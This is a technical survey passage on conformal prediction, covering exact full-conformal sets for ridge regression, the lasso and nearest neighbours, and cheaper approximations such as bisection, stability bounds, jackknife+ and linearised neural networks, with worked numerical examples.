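On four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 cases each, coverage often fell short of the 90% target. With GPT-4o mini, one method covered only 69% to 79%. Methods that reached 90% gave intervals at least 2.8 points wide. Sheng and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the small number of cases, but the conformal guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, and averaging over 30 random splits should have removed most of the chance variation. One possible cause is that the same cases were used both to fit the regression and to calibrate it, which makes the correction too small.

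A single judge may also have peculiarities that others lack. In *Robust Conformal Consensus* (September 2026), Liu combines the intervals of the same three judges by averaging their lower ends and upper ends separately, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others in the past. Averaging breaks the coverage guarantee, so Liu recalibrates the combined interval on another tenth of the data and proves that this restores the guarantee.

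The reported results don't match the proof. On one set of reasoning problems, the combined 90% intervals had 74.0% coverage, compared with 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7% for the three judges alone. A working recalibration should have widened the intervals until they covered about 90%. Instead, the combined width of 2.54 is almost exactly the average of the judges' widths, and most of the other results follow the same pattern. Liu concludes that several judges give more stable intervals than one, but these results show little more than that an average is less extreme than its inputs.

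## Computing the full conformal range exactly

Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate output. Since an output can be any real number, each test input requires infinitely many refits. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (2026) calls the method computationally prohibitive for this reason. Even trying 100 candidates for each of 1,000 test inputs would require 100,000 fits.

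For a few models, a formula gives the errors for every candidate at once. *Ridge Regression Confidence Machine* (Nouretdinov, Melluish and Vovk, 2001) gives an exact method for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Ordinary least squares is the case with no penalty.

### The running example in full

Adding the pair (4, y) to the three observations changes the least-squares slope to

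θ = (14.7 + 4y) / 30.

Raising y by one unit always raises the slope θ by 4/30, so every prediction changes at a constant rate. The new case's error is y − 4θ, or 0.467y − 1.96, and the other three errors are also linear in y.

The p-value p(y) depends only on how many errors are at least as large as the candidate's, ignoring signs. As y changes, that number can change only where the candidate's error equals another one in size. For the third observation, this happens when

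Either 1.83 − 0.4y = 0.467y − 1.96, which gives y = 4.37, or 1.83 − 0.4y = −(0.467y − 1.96), which gives y = 1.95.

The solutions use the unrounded coefficient, 7/15. Between these two values, the third observation has the larger error. The table gives the same calculation for all three observations.

| Observation | Error after refitting | Candidates for which this error is at least as large as the candidate's |
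|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | 0.71 − 0.133y | 3.75 to 4.45 |
| (2, 1.8) | 0.82 − 0.267y | 3.79 to 5.70 |
| (3, 3.3) | 1.83 − 0.4y | 1.95 to 4.37 |

If a candidate lies in k of these ranges, its p-value is (k + 1)/4. The 75% set contains every candidate with a p-value above 0.25. These candidates lie in at least one range, so the set runs from 1.95 to 5.70. The 50% set requires a p-value above 0.5, which means lying in at least two ranges, and runs from 3.75 to 4.45. The same six crossing points give the set for every level.

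### The general formula and its cost

With several input variables, x is a list of numbers and the model has one coefficient per variable. Let ŷ be the original model's prediction at the new input x, and let eᵢ be its error on training case i. Ridge regression with penalty a uses the matrix M = Σxⱼxⱼᵀ + aI, summed over the training cases. Define

hᵢ = xᵢᵀM⁻¹x and h = xᵀM⁻¹x.

Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, give the errors after adding candidate y in a form that needs only the original fit:

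- training case i: eᵢ − hᵢ(y − ŷ)/(1 + h),
- new case: (y − ŷ)/(1 + h).

Setting the two equal in size gives the crossing points

ŷ + eᵢ(1 + h)/(1 + hᵢ) and ŷ − eᵢ(1 + h)/(1 − hᵢ).

The third observation is only 0.15 from the original line, but its hᵢ is 12/14, so the second formula divides by 0.143 and gives a crossing point 2.25 below the prediction of 4.2.

The whole algorithm is short:

1. Fit the model once to the n training cases.
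2. For a new input, compute the crossing points, of which there are at most 2n.
3. Sort them.
4. Go through them in order, updating the number of training cases whose error is at least as large as the candidate's.
5. Keep every stretch where this number plus one, divided by n + 1, exceeds α.

*Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression* (Burnaev and Vovk, 2014) gives the running time as O(n log n), the time needed to sort the crossing points. Computing the hᵢ adds roughly one multiplication per training case and variable. With 100,000 training cases, an ordinary computer can therefore find the exact set in a fraction of a second. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the same calculation works for any method whose predictions are linear in y, including various forms of kernel regression.

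The calculation also works for other scores, such as the leave-one-out score, which measures each case's error under a model fitted to all the other cases. For ridge regression, this needs no extra fits, because Tailor and colleagues' formula divides each ordinary error by one minus that case's leverage, a measure of how strongly its own output pulls its prediction. In the running example, the 75% set shrinks from 1.95–5.70 to 3.70–4.70. The new input is the largest of the four, so the new case pulls the line towards itself more than any other case does. This makes its ordinary error look small, an effect that the leave-one-out score removes.

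Both sets have the same 75% guarantee. Tailor and colleagues write that researchers have not settled which score is best, but in their experiments, a compromise that divides by the square root did better than either.

### Why the exact set can have gaps

If the new input is 5 instead of 4, the exact 75% set contains every value up to 8.18 and every value from 11.1 upwards, but nothing in between. It excludes 10 but includes 12, although 12 is further from the original prediction of 5.25.

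A candidate of 10 has an error of 1.71 after refitting, just above the third observation's error of 1.68. With a candidate of 12, the errors are 2.42 and 2.45, so the third observation has the larger error. Each increase in y tilts the line so much that the error at input 3 grows faster than the error at input 5, because hᵢ is 15/14 for the third observation, which is more than 1. The gap is therefore not evidence of how the outcomes are distributed, or of two separate groups like the morning and evening parcel deliveries.

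If every hᵢ lies between −1 and 1, the set is a single interval. Each training case then has the larger error on one interval around ŷ, so moving the candidate away from ŷ can only lower its p-value. In the running example, the condition holds for positive inputs below 14/3, or about 4.67. Otherwise, a training case may have the larger error on two separate rays, on a single ray, on the whole line or nowhere (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2014, *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*).

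Gaps mainly affect inputs far from a small training set, since the hᵢ generally shrink as the data grow. Hong and Nasreddine (2026), in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction*, object that an analyst can't ensure the condition in advance because it depends on the data. They propose a different score based on a quadratic polynomial, with parameters the analyst can set so that the exact set is always an interval.

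Gammerman and Vovk replace the set with the smallest interval that contains it. This cannot lower the coverage, but at input 5 it returns the whole number line. Raising the ridge penalty to 2 also removes the gap there, but the resulting interval, from −17.7 to 5.3, is hardly more useful. The leave-one-out score gives a much narrower 75% set at this input, from 4.86 to 5.72.

### Testing each side separately

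Burnaev and Vovk simplify the calculation by keeping the signs of the errors. One test rejects candidates whose error is too high compared with the others, and a second rejects those whose error is too low. Each test uses half of the miscoverage level α. An error now crosses the candidate's only once, at

tᵢ = ŷ + eᵢ(1 + h)/(1 + hᵢ),

provided that hᵢ is greater than −1. The ends of the range are then simply two of the sorted values tᵢ, and there can be no gaps.

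In the running example, the tᵢ are 3.79, 4.37 and 4.45, and the 50% range runs from 3.79 to 4.45. The 75% range is infinite because it allows an error rate of only 12.5% on each side, and three observations are too few to give a finite bound at that rate. A finite 90% range needs at least 19 observations, compared with nine when using absolute errors.

Burnaev and Vovk also calculate the loss in precision from not assuming normal noise when the noise is normal. The ends of the conformal range differ from those of the standard ridge interval by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. For a 90% range with 1,000 observations, their formula gives a typical difference of about 0.06 noise standard deviations at each end. The much larger difference in the running example therefore comes from having only three observations.

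### Following the lasso from kink to kink

The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It minimizes

½ Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|.

This sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which helps when there are more variables than cases. As the candidate y changes, a coefficient may reach zero and stay there for a while, or move away from zero. The solution has a kink at each such change. Between kinks, all coefficients and errors are linear in y.

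Lei (2017), in *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy*, uses this to compute the exact set. The algorithm starts with the lasso's prediction as the candidate y. Adding a case that the model already fits perfectly doesn't change the coefficients, so the original ones are correct there. The algorithm then computes how the coefficients move as y rises and how far y can rise before the next kink. On that stretch, it finds the crossing points as in ridge regression. It then updates the list of nonzero coefficients and continues to the next kink. Afterwards, it repeats the process for falling y.

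The running example shows why the kinks matter. With λ = 3, the lasso predicts 3.34 at input 4. As y falls, the slope shrinks to zero at y = −2.93 and stays there until y = −4.43. While the slope is zero, each observation's error is the absolute value of its output. The third observation's error is 3.3, which the candidate's error equals at y = −3.3, so the exact 75% set is −3.30 to 4.26. If we ignored the kink at −2.93 and extended the first stretch, the two errors would be equal at y = −8.55 instead, and the lower end of the set would be wrong.

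In a simulation with 100 training cases and ten variables, Lei's exact algorithm took 0.045 seconds for 100 test inputs. Trying a grid of candidates took 32 seconds, and split conformal prediction took 0.008 seconds. The exact intervals were 7% narrower than the split ones. With 200 cases and 500 variables, the exact method took 7.8 seconds and split conformal prediction took 0.01 seconds, and the exact intervals were 12% narrower.

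In these experiments, Lei searched only a range somewhat wider than that of the training outputs, rather than the whole number line. Even limiting the search to the range of the training outputs would lower coverage by at most 2/(n + 1), or about two percentage points with 100 cases. In the larger simulation, the search also stopped at the ends of the piece containing the lasso's prediction, so it would have missed any separate piece. This seems to have done little harm, as coverage was close to the 90% target in the setting behind these figures.

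### How many kinks there can be

Following the path is fast only if it has few kinks. In *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*, Mairal and Yu (2012) prove that with p variables, the lasso solution can have up to (3ᵖ + 1)/2 linear segments as the penalty λ changes, or about 1.7 billion for 20 variables. They construct this worst case by adding specially designed variables one at a time, each of which roughly triples the number of segments.

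Conformal prediction changes y and keeps λ fixed, but the same worst case applies. Rotating the data leaves the lasso solution unchanged, and a suitable rotation makes every output zero except the last. The signs of the coefficients then depend only on the ratio of that output to λ. Raising the candidate output therefore produces the same sequence of segments as lowering λ.

Real data are unlikely to produce so many segments. In *The Well Tempered Lasso*, Li and Singer (2018) prove that the number of segments is polynomial in the size of the problem if the observed data contain a tiny amount of noise. They also study changes in λ, and their experiments on real datasets closely match the analysis.

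Rounding errors can cause problems sooner. Mairal and Yu warn that path-following can fail when a segment is shorter than the computer's numerical precision. Ndiaye and Takeuchi (2019), in *Computing Full Conformal Prediction Set with Approximate Homotopy*, add that repeatedly inverting matrices can be unstable when the matrices are nearly singular, as happens when some variables nearly duplicate others.

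Hong and Nasreddine go further and question whether the lasso method is exact. The lasso has no closed-form solution, so in practice software approximates the starting fit, and they argue that this voids the coverage guarantee. Strictly speaking, they are right about a solver that stops at some tolerance. But once the nonzero coefficients and their signs are known, the rest is a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve as accurately as it solves ridge regression. Any small remaining error matters only if the true output falls between the computed endpoint and the exact one.

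### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour regression predicts the average output of the k training cases closest to the new input. A candidate y affects a training case's error only if the new input is among that case's k nearest neighbours, in which case raising y by one unit changes the error by 1/k. The new case's own error always changes by a full unit, so the exact set is a single interval when k is at least 2.

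With k = 2 in the running example, the prediction at input 4 is 2.55, the average of 1.8 and 3.3. Only the third observation has the new case among its two nearest neighbours. The exact 75% set runs from 0.3 to 3.9. It excludes 4.2, the value that the straight line predicts, because averages of past outputs cannot continue a rising trend.

Most of the computing time goes into finding the neighbours of every training case. Papadopoulos and colleagues' algorithm repeats this search for each new input, which takes time proportional to n². *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) introduces a method that finds the neighbours once, in advance, and then updates only the cases that gain the new input as a neighbour. With 100,000 training cases, this reduced the time for one exact prediction from an hour to 9.3 seconds. Split conformal prediction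 took about 0.005 seconds.

### Why this does not extend to neural networks

All of these methods require knowing how the refitted model changes with the candidate y. A neural network combines its weights nonlinearly across many layers, so the weights with the lowest loss are not a linear, or even piecewise linear, function of y. Tailor and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, so the ridge formulas apply, but the resulting set is only approximate.

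The best fit can also jump as the candidate value of y changes. Suppose that in the running example we fit either a line through the origin or a constant, whichever has the smaller squared error. With a candidate just above 2.02, the line fits better, and the candidate's error is 1.02, the second largest of the four. Just below 2.02, the constant fits better, and the candidate's error drops to 0.06, the smallest of the four. The rank changes without any two errors being equal, so solving for crossing points would miss the change. With two models, we can check where the choice switches. But a network's loss can have a great many local minima, and we don't know the values of y at which training would switch from one to another.

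The weights that training returns also depend on the random starting point and the order of the cases. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors* points out that in gradient descent, the effect of each training case depends on the cases before it. Replacing one case therefore means redoing every step after it. Ndiaye and Takeuchi note that a computer generally can't fit even a convex model exactly for a single value of y.

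Ndiaye and Takeuchi describe exact computation for general regression models as "challenging and still open", meaning nobody knows an efficient method. The proved results concern narrower questions and do not show that the exact set is hard to compute. Mairal and Yu's theorem shows that following the lasso path can take exponentially many steps, but another algorithm might find the ends of the set without following the path. The same limitation applies to a result that Ndiaye and Takeuchi cite from *An Exponential Lower Bound on the Complexity of Regularization Paths* (Gärtner, Jaggi and Maria, 2009), which concerns support vector machines and changes in the penalty.

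Finding a network's best possible weights is NP-hard even for very small networks, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. But a conformal set for a trained network depends on the weights that training returns, which may be far from the best ones, so this result does not show that computing the set exactly is hard.

An exact method that treats training as a black box, using only the refitted errors for each candidate it tries, must test every candidate, because any untested one could belong to the set. If outputs are stored as 32-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion candidates. At one minute per training run, computing the exact set for a single test input would take about 8,000 years. Any faster exact method would have to use some knowledge of how training responds to y.

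## Cheaper approximations to the full conformal range

Exact algorithms exist for only a few models, such as ridge regression and the lasso. For other models, an analyst can test fewer candidate values, estimate the effect of refitting without actually refitting, or use a test that needs less computation. These options differ in how many fits they need and whether they keep the coverage guarantee.

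### A grid of candidates

The simplest approximation tests only the candidates on a grid and reports the range from the lowest to the highest one that passes. In the running example, a grid with steps of 0.5 keeps the candidates from 2.0 to 5.5 at the 75% level. The exact set runs from 1.95 to 5.70, so the reported range is too narrow at both ends and would miss a true output of 5.6. Ndiaye and Takeuchi (2021) warn in *Root-finding Approaches for Computing Conformal Prediction Set* that grids can lose the coverage guarantee. A grid also needs one fit per candidate for every test input.

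Rounding the training outputs to the same grid restores the guarantee. The analyst runs the test on the rounded data and reports every value that rounds to a candidate that passed. If the grid is fixed in advance, every case is rounded by the same rule, so the rounded cases are still exchangeable and the usual proof applies. In the example, the outputs become 1.0, 2.0 and 3.5. The candidates from 2.0 to 5.5 pass again, so the reported range is 1.75 to 5.75. This takes the same number of fits as before, but the model now learns from slightly wrong outputs.

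Ndiaye and Takeuchi propose fitting the model at a few candidates and assuming its predictions change linearly between them. The analyst can then solve for the crossing points as in ridge regression. The assumption holds exactly for least squares, so two fits are enough to recover the full range of 1.95 to 5.70. For other models, the guarantee holds only if the interpolated model treats all cases alike, and it normally doesn't, because only the new case's output moves to the grid points. Their general remedy is to average over every possible order of the cases, but ten training cases plus the new one already have about 40 million orders.

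### Searching for the two ends

If the set is an interval, there is no need to test candidates all along it. Ndiaye and Takeuchi find each end by bisection:

1. Find a candidate that passes the test, usually the original model's prediction, and a rejected candidate on each side of it.
2. Test the midpoint between the passing candidate and the rejected one above it. The midpoint then replaces whichever of the two had the same result.
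3. Repeat until the two are close enough, then do the same below.

To find the upper end in the running example, we can start from 4.2, which passes, and 14.2, which doesn't. The test rejects 9.2 and 6.7, keeps 5.45 and rejects 6.075, so after four fits the upper end lies between 5.45 and 6.075. Each fit halves the gap, so narrowing a gap of length L to ε takes log₂(L/ε) fits, rounded up. For a length of 10 and a precision of 0.001, that is 14 fits per end, or 28 for both, plus a few to find the starting points.

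Each endpoint of the full conformal range lies between the last candidate that passed and the last one rejected. Reporting the rejected candidate keeps the guarantee and widens the range by at most 0.001 at each end.

This search works for any training procedure that treats the cases alike, including gradient descent stopped after 100 steps, but it must be repeated for every test input. For a network that takes a minute to train, 1,000 test inputs would take 28,000 minutes, or about 19 days.

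Bisection fails if the set has gaps, like the 75% set at input 5 in the running example. A search between 5.25 and 10 finds the end at 8.18 and misses the values from 11.1 upwards. Ndiaye and Takeuchi give a condition that rules out gaps, but checking it is as hard as computing the p-value for every candidate. They suggest previewing the p-values on a coarse grid with roughly fitted models, which reveals large gaps but not necessarily small ones.

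### Reusing a fit for other candidates

A model fitted with one candidate is often nearly optimal for nearby candidates too. The approximate homotopy method, which Ndiaye and Takeuchi published in 2019, reuses a fit until its loss could exceed the minimum by more than ε, then refits. To allow for the inexact fit, it counts a training case's error as at least as large as the candidate's even if it is smaller by up to 2√(2νε), where ν bounds the loss's curvature. With ν = 1 and ε = 0.00005, this allowance is 0.02.

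The result can have gaps, and it keeps the guarantee because it is an outer bound. The number of fits is proportional to the length of the range searched divided by √ε. Halving the slack therefore doubles the number of fits, whereas bisection needs only one more fit per end to halve its error. The method also needs a computable limit on how far each fit is from the best one, which is rarely available outside convex problems.

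Ndiaye (2022), in *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets*, reduces this to one fit per test input. The method requires a number τᵢ for each case, the most that its error can change when the candidate changes. The analyst fits the model with any one candidate, adds τᵢ to each training error, and takes the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these enlarged errors, Q. The range is

f(x) ± (Q + τ), where τ is the limit for the new case.

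This range contains the full conformal set, so it keeps the guarantee. In the running example, suppose we know that the output lies between 0 and 8.4. Using 4.2 as the candidate leaves the slope at 1.05, and any other candidate in that range changes the slope by at most 0.56, so the predictions at inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 change by at most 0.56, 1.12, 1.68 and 2.24. After we enlarge each training error by its bound, the largest is 1.83. Adding the bound of 2.24 at input 4 gives a 75% range of 4.2 ± 4.07, or 0.13 to 8.27, which is more than twice as wide as the exact set.

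With more data, each case has less influence, so the extra width shrinks, often in proportion to 1/n. In Ndiaye's experiments on real data, using absolute-error regression with a ridge penalty, the ranges were often very similar to those from bisection, and they were 20 to 30 times faster to compute. Ndiaye acknowledges that the limits are hard to derive for neural networks and may be unreliable or too loose to be useful.

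Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, objects more generally that the limits must hold in the worst case, and they typically don't when the number of input variables is not small compared with the number of cases. When they do hold, even a naive interval based on the model's errors on its own training data has adequate coverage in large samples. The method is therefore most accurate where conformal prediction is least needed, although the naive interval has no guarantee in small samples.

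### Tighter limits for kernel regression

In *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026) let the limits depend on the candidate. They fit curves with a kernel, a penalty of strength λ on the curve's norm, and a smooth loss such as log-cosh, which is less sensitive to outliers than squared error. No known formula gives the exact set for such losses.

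One approximation fits the model once per test input, with an arbitrary candidate z. For any other candidate y, it estimates every error, with a proven limit on how wrong each estimate can be. Counting every training case whose error could be at least as large as the candidate's gives an outer bound on the set, and counting only those whose error must be that large gives an inner bound. The exact set lies between the two, so comparing them shows how much width the approximation might be adding.

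In the simplest version, the estimate for y is just the fit for z, which gives Ndiaye's method again. The extra length is then at most

8ρκ / (λ(n + 1)),

where ρ is the steepest slope of the loss and κ the largest value of the kernel when both of its inputs are the same case. With ρ = κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and 999 training cases, the range is at most 0.08 too long.

A better estimate uses an influence function, which predicts to first order how the fitted curve moves as the candidate changes from z to y. The error in the fitted curve shrinks in proportion to 1/(λ³n²) instead of 1/(λn). Analysts usually weaken the penalty λ as data accumulate, which reduces this gain. If λ falls in proportion to n^(−0.33), as in the paper's simulations, the two rates become roughly 1/n and 1/n^0.67. The influence function requires inverting a matrix with n + 1 rows. Standard inversion methods take eight times as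 long when the number of cases doubles, though faster approximate methods exist.

### Leaving cases out instead of adding one

Unlike all the methods above, cross-conformal prediction fits its models without a candidate value for the new case, so it can reuse the same fits for every test input. The analyst divides the data into K folds, often ten, and fits K models, each to all the data except one fold. The analyst then computes each training case's error using the model fitted without that case's fold. To test a candidate, the analyst compares its error with each training case's error under that same model, and computes the p-value from the number of training cases whose error is at least as large.

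This method uses every case for both fitting and calibration, but its guarantee is weaker. Razafindrakoto and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Barber and colleagues that coverage is at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n), which is 75.5% for a 90% target and 1,000 cases. Ndiaye and Takeuchi consider the method's practical performance fairly acceptable.

Jackknife+ takes this to the limit, with one fold per case. Let f₋ᵢ be the model fitted without case i, and Rᵢ the absolute error of that model on case i. As Cong and Liu (2026), in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, set it out, the interval runs

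- from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value of f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ
- to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value of f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

The running example needs three fits:

| Case left out | Slope | Error on that case | Prediction at 4 | Prediction minus and plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | 1.038 | 0.16 | 4.15 | 3.99 and 4.32 |
| (2, 1.8) | 1.110 | 0.42 | 4.44 | 4.02 and 4.86 |
| (3, 3.3) | 0.960 | 0.42 | 3.84 | 3.42 and 4.26 |

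For α = 0.25, the interval runs from 3.42 to 4.86, the lowest and highest values in the last column. Its guaranteed coverage is 1 − 2α, or 50%.

The factor of 2 comes from a counting argument. All n + 1 cases, including the new one, are compared in pairs, each time using a model fitted without either case in the pair. The worse case in a pair is the one with the larger error. If the interval misses the true output, the new case is the worse one in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons.

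Suppose s of the n + 1 cases are each worse in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of their comparisons. Each comparison has at most one worse case, so some member of this group is worse in at most (s − 1)/2 of its comparisons with the other members. It has only n + 1 − s comparisons with cases outside the group, so it can reach the required total only if s is less than 2α(n + 1). The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so the probability of a miss is less than 2α.

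Jackknife-minmax is a more conservative version that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. It subtracts the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest Rᵢ from the lowest of the predictions f₋ᵢ(x) and adds it to the highest. In the running example this gives 3.42 to 4.86 again, but on larger datasets the range is usually wider than the one from jackknife+.

The 1 − 2α guarantee allows for unfavourable cases that may be rare in practice. In Cong and Liu's simulations with 100 training cases and a 90% target, coverage was 87% to 90% for jackknife+ and 91% to 94% for jackknife-minmax, whose intervals were 7% to 19% wider.

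### Estimating the leave-one-out fits

Jackknife+ needs one fit per training case, which is slow on large datasets. Cong and Liu fit the model once and estimate the effect of removing each case with one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a parabola and jumps to its minimum. For a model that is linear in its coefficients θ, the estimate is

θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + J⁻¹xᵢ ℓ′ᵢ / (1 − xᵢᵀJ⁻¹xᵢ ℓ″ᵢ),

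where ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ are the first and second derivatives of case i's loss with respect to its prediction, and J is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. For least squares the loss is a parabola, so the estimate is exact. Removing the third observation gives

1.05 − (3 × 0.15 / 14) / (1 − 9/14) = 0.96,

the same slope as in the table.

Cong and Liu timed exact and estimated versions on two real datasets. They used linear models with a non-quadratic penalty, so the estimates were not exact.

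| Method | Concrete strength: time | Concrete strength: average width | Energy efficiency: time | Energy efficiency: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife+ | 1.73 s | 37.09 | 1.66 s | 12.04 |
| Estimated jackknife+ | 0.07 s | 37.09 | 0.05 s | 12.04 |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1.57 s | 37.86 | 1.06 s | 12.22 |
| Estimated jackknife-minmax | 0.04 s | 37.87 | 0.04 s | 12.22 |

Coverage was identical for the exact and estimated versions of each method. Cong and Liu say the acceleration is more significant with more input variables, which is true of the seconds saved but not of the ratio of running times. With 100 simulated cases and the stronger of two penalties, the estimated jackknife+ was about 19 times faster than the exact version with 50 variables but only four times faster with 200.

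Cong and Liu prove only an asymptotic guarantee that coverage is at least 1 − 2α, or 1 − α for the minmax version, minus an amount that goes to zero as the numbers of cases and variables grow together. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a smooth, convex loss, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

### A threshold that ignores the candidate

In full conformal prediction, the training cases' errors change with the candidate, and so does the threshold for rejecting it. Amann's fast formula computes the threshold once, from the training cases alone, and keeps a candidate if its score is no larger than that threshold.

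In the running example, the largest of the three original errors is 0.30. A candidate y has an error of |y − 4.2| / 2.14 after refitting, so the 75% set is 4.2 ± 0.64, or 3.56 to 4.84. The exact set, 1.95 to 5.70, is much wider because the formula leaves out how a low candidate increases the third observation's error.

The formula is more accurate here with the leave-one-out score. It gives a threshold of 0.42 and a set of 3.78 to 4.62, while the exact set with this score is 3.70 to 4.70. Amann shows that with this score the formula is identical to the ordinary jackknife, a much older method that adds and subtracts a quantile of the leave-one-out errors around the original prediction. The jackknife therefore approximates full conformal prediction.

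The number of fits depends on the score and the model. With the ordinary residual, ridge regression and nearest neighbours need one fit in total. With the leave-one-out score, a general model needs n + 1 fits, which serve all test inputs. For other models with the ordinary residual, Amann gives a bisection algorithm that works if the candidate's error falls steadily to a minimum and then rises. It needs at most 58 fits per test input to search between −8 and 8 to a precision of 0.001. Bisection on the full conformal set usually takes about half as many and keeps the finite-sample guarantee, so the formula seems less attractive for these models. Its advantage is that the limit of 58 includes finding a starting point, a step for which Ndiaye and Takeuchi give no limit.

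Amann's guarantee applies in large samples and requires a stable score, so removing one training case must change the new case's score by an amount that tends to zero. This condition is weaker than Ndiaye's worst-case limits. If the scores also remain bounded in probability and have a well-behaved continuous distribution, coverage given the training data approaches the target. The same holds for full conformal prediction, so the failure that Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed cannot persist in large samples under these conditions.

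Amann also shows that, with the leave-one-out score, full conformal prediction, n-fold cross-conformal prediction, the jackknife and jackknife+ have the same coverage in large samples if the model is stable, so the one that needs the least computation is preferable. If the model is unstable, the ordinary jackknife's coverage can be close to zero, while jackknife+ still has coverage of at least 1 − 2α.

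### Linearising a neural network

Tailor and colleagues apply the ridge formulas to a trained network. They compute its gradient φ(x), a list of how much the prediction at x changes per unit change in each weight. Near the trained weights θ*, the network is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + φ(x)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

This is a linear model with φ(x) in place of the input variables. Let H be the sum of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training cases, plus the penalty on the weights. Adding a candidate y at the new input x moves the weights by approximately

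H⁻¹φ(x) · (y − f(x; θ*)) / (1 + h), where h = φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x).

This formula, in which H replaces the exact second derivatives of the loss, is called "Gauss-Newton influence". Every error is now linear in y, so the algorithm for ridge regression finds the set without a grid. The method needs only one training run for all test inputs. The main extra computation is inverting H, which has one row per weight. For large networks, Tailor and colleagues therefore use approximations that need less computation, such as treating only the last layer's weights as variable.

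The table shows their results for 90% intervals. Split conformal prediction trained the network on half of the training data and calibrated on the other half. The repaired variant in the last column also splits the data.

| Dataset (number of cases) | Split conformal: width, coverage | Gauss-Newton: width, coverage | Repaired variant: width, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (308) | 2.55, 89.6% | 1.59, 87.4% | 1.99, 89.4% |
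| Boston housing (506) | 10.64, 89.6% | 9.18, 90.6% | 13.10, 90.1% |
| Energy (768) | 1.94, 89.4% | 1.46, 88.3% | 1.75, 90.5% |
| Bike rental (10,886) | 131.1, 90.3% | 98.8, 89.4% | 128.3, 90.0% |
| Protein (45,730) | 13.04, 89.8% | 10.24, 87.5% | 12.66, 89.8% |
| Facebook (81,311) | 16.39, 90.0% | 18.40, 90.5% | 21.47, 90.1% |

On the yacht data, the Gauss-Newton intervals were 38% narrower than the split ones, partly because they covered fewer cases. Tailor and colleagues accept the 87.4% coverage because a single calibration set of that size could miss the target by this much by chance. But the figure is an average over ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, which should even out some of the chance variation, so the shortfall on this dataset may well be real.

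They count the protein result as a failure. Its coverage of 87.5% is almost the same as on the yacht data, but the protein data has too many cases for chance to explain the shortfall. More data doesn't remove the error, because it comes from the approximation. The formula assumes that the trained weights minimize the loss and that the network stays close to linear as the weights change, and neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

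The repaired variant trains the network and computes the gradients φ on half of the data. On the other half, it refits the linear model exactly and runs full conformal prediction for ridge regression. The usual guarantee holds because the calibration cases were not used to choose the gradients and the linear model's response to each candidate is exact. The network still needs only one training run. On the protein data, the variant brought coverage back to 89.8%, with intervals 3% narrower than the split ones, but on the Boston and Facebook data its intervals were clearly wider.

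It did much better at locating pets' faces in photographs, where the model predicts the four coordinates of a box. At the 90% level, its regions had 40% of the volume of the split conformal regions, and its coverage was 91.3%, compared with 91.8% for split conformal. The unrepaired method had 94.1% coverage with about half the split conformal volume.

A simpler use of the same matrix is to normalise the split conformal residuals by dividing each by √(1 + h). This reduced the average width from 2.55 to 2.27 on the yacht data and from 13.04 to 12.43 on the protein data.

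### Time, width or guarantee

The table compares the number of fits for 1,000 training cases and 100 test inputs, with α = 0.1.

| Method | Fits | Guaranteed coverage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 100 candidates, training outputs also rounded | 10,000 | 90% | Time |
| Bisection, with the settings above | About 2,800 | 90% if the set is an interval | Time |
| Stability or kernel bounds | 100 | 90% if the limits are correct | Width |
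| Jackknife-minmax | 1,000 | 90% | Time and width |
| Jackknife+ | 1,000 | 80% | Time and guarantee |
| Ten-fold cross-conformal | 10 | 75.5% | Guarantee |
| Estimated jackknife+ | 1 | 80% in the limit | Guarantee |
| Fast formula with ridge regression | 1 | 90% in the limit, if stable | Guarantee |
| Gauss-Newton influence | 1 | None | Guarantee |
| Gauss-Newton, repaired | 1 | 90% | Width |
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | Width |

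Even the slow methods are practical for a model that fits in a few milliseconds. A grid took 32 seconds in Lei's lasso simulation, a wait many analysts could accept. For a network that takes an hour to train, bisection would take almost four months for the same 100 inputs, so only methods that fit the model once, and perhaps ten-fold cross-conformal prediction, are realistic.

The case for approximating full conformal prediction is strongest with a few hundred observations, where splitting the data widens the intervals most. However, a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples is least reassuring on datasets this small. With many thousands of cases, splitting usually widens the intervals only slightly. Large networks can be an exception. The bike-rental intervals were 25% narrower without splitting, at almost the same coverage, but the protein result shows why an analyst should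 check such a gain on held-out data.

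## Exact and relaxed bounds on a neural network's output

Full conformal prediction is slow for neural networks because it refits them, but finding a range can be hard even when the network never changes. Suppose an engineer has a trained network f and a sensor that measures the input x only to within some error. The engineer wants the lowest and highest output that the true input could produce:

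min f(x) and max f(x), over all x between x_L and x_U.

The weights may be uncertain too, for example because a small chip stores them with fewer digits than the original network. The engineer then searches over intervals of weights as well.

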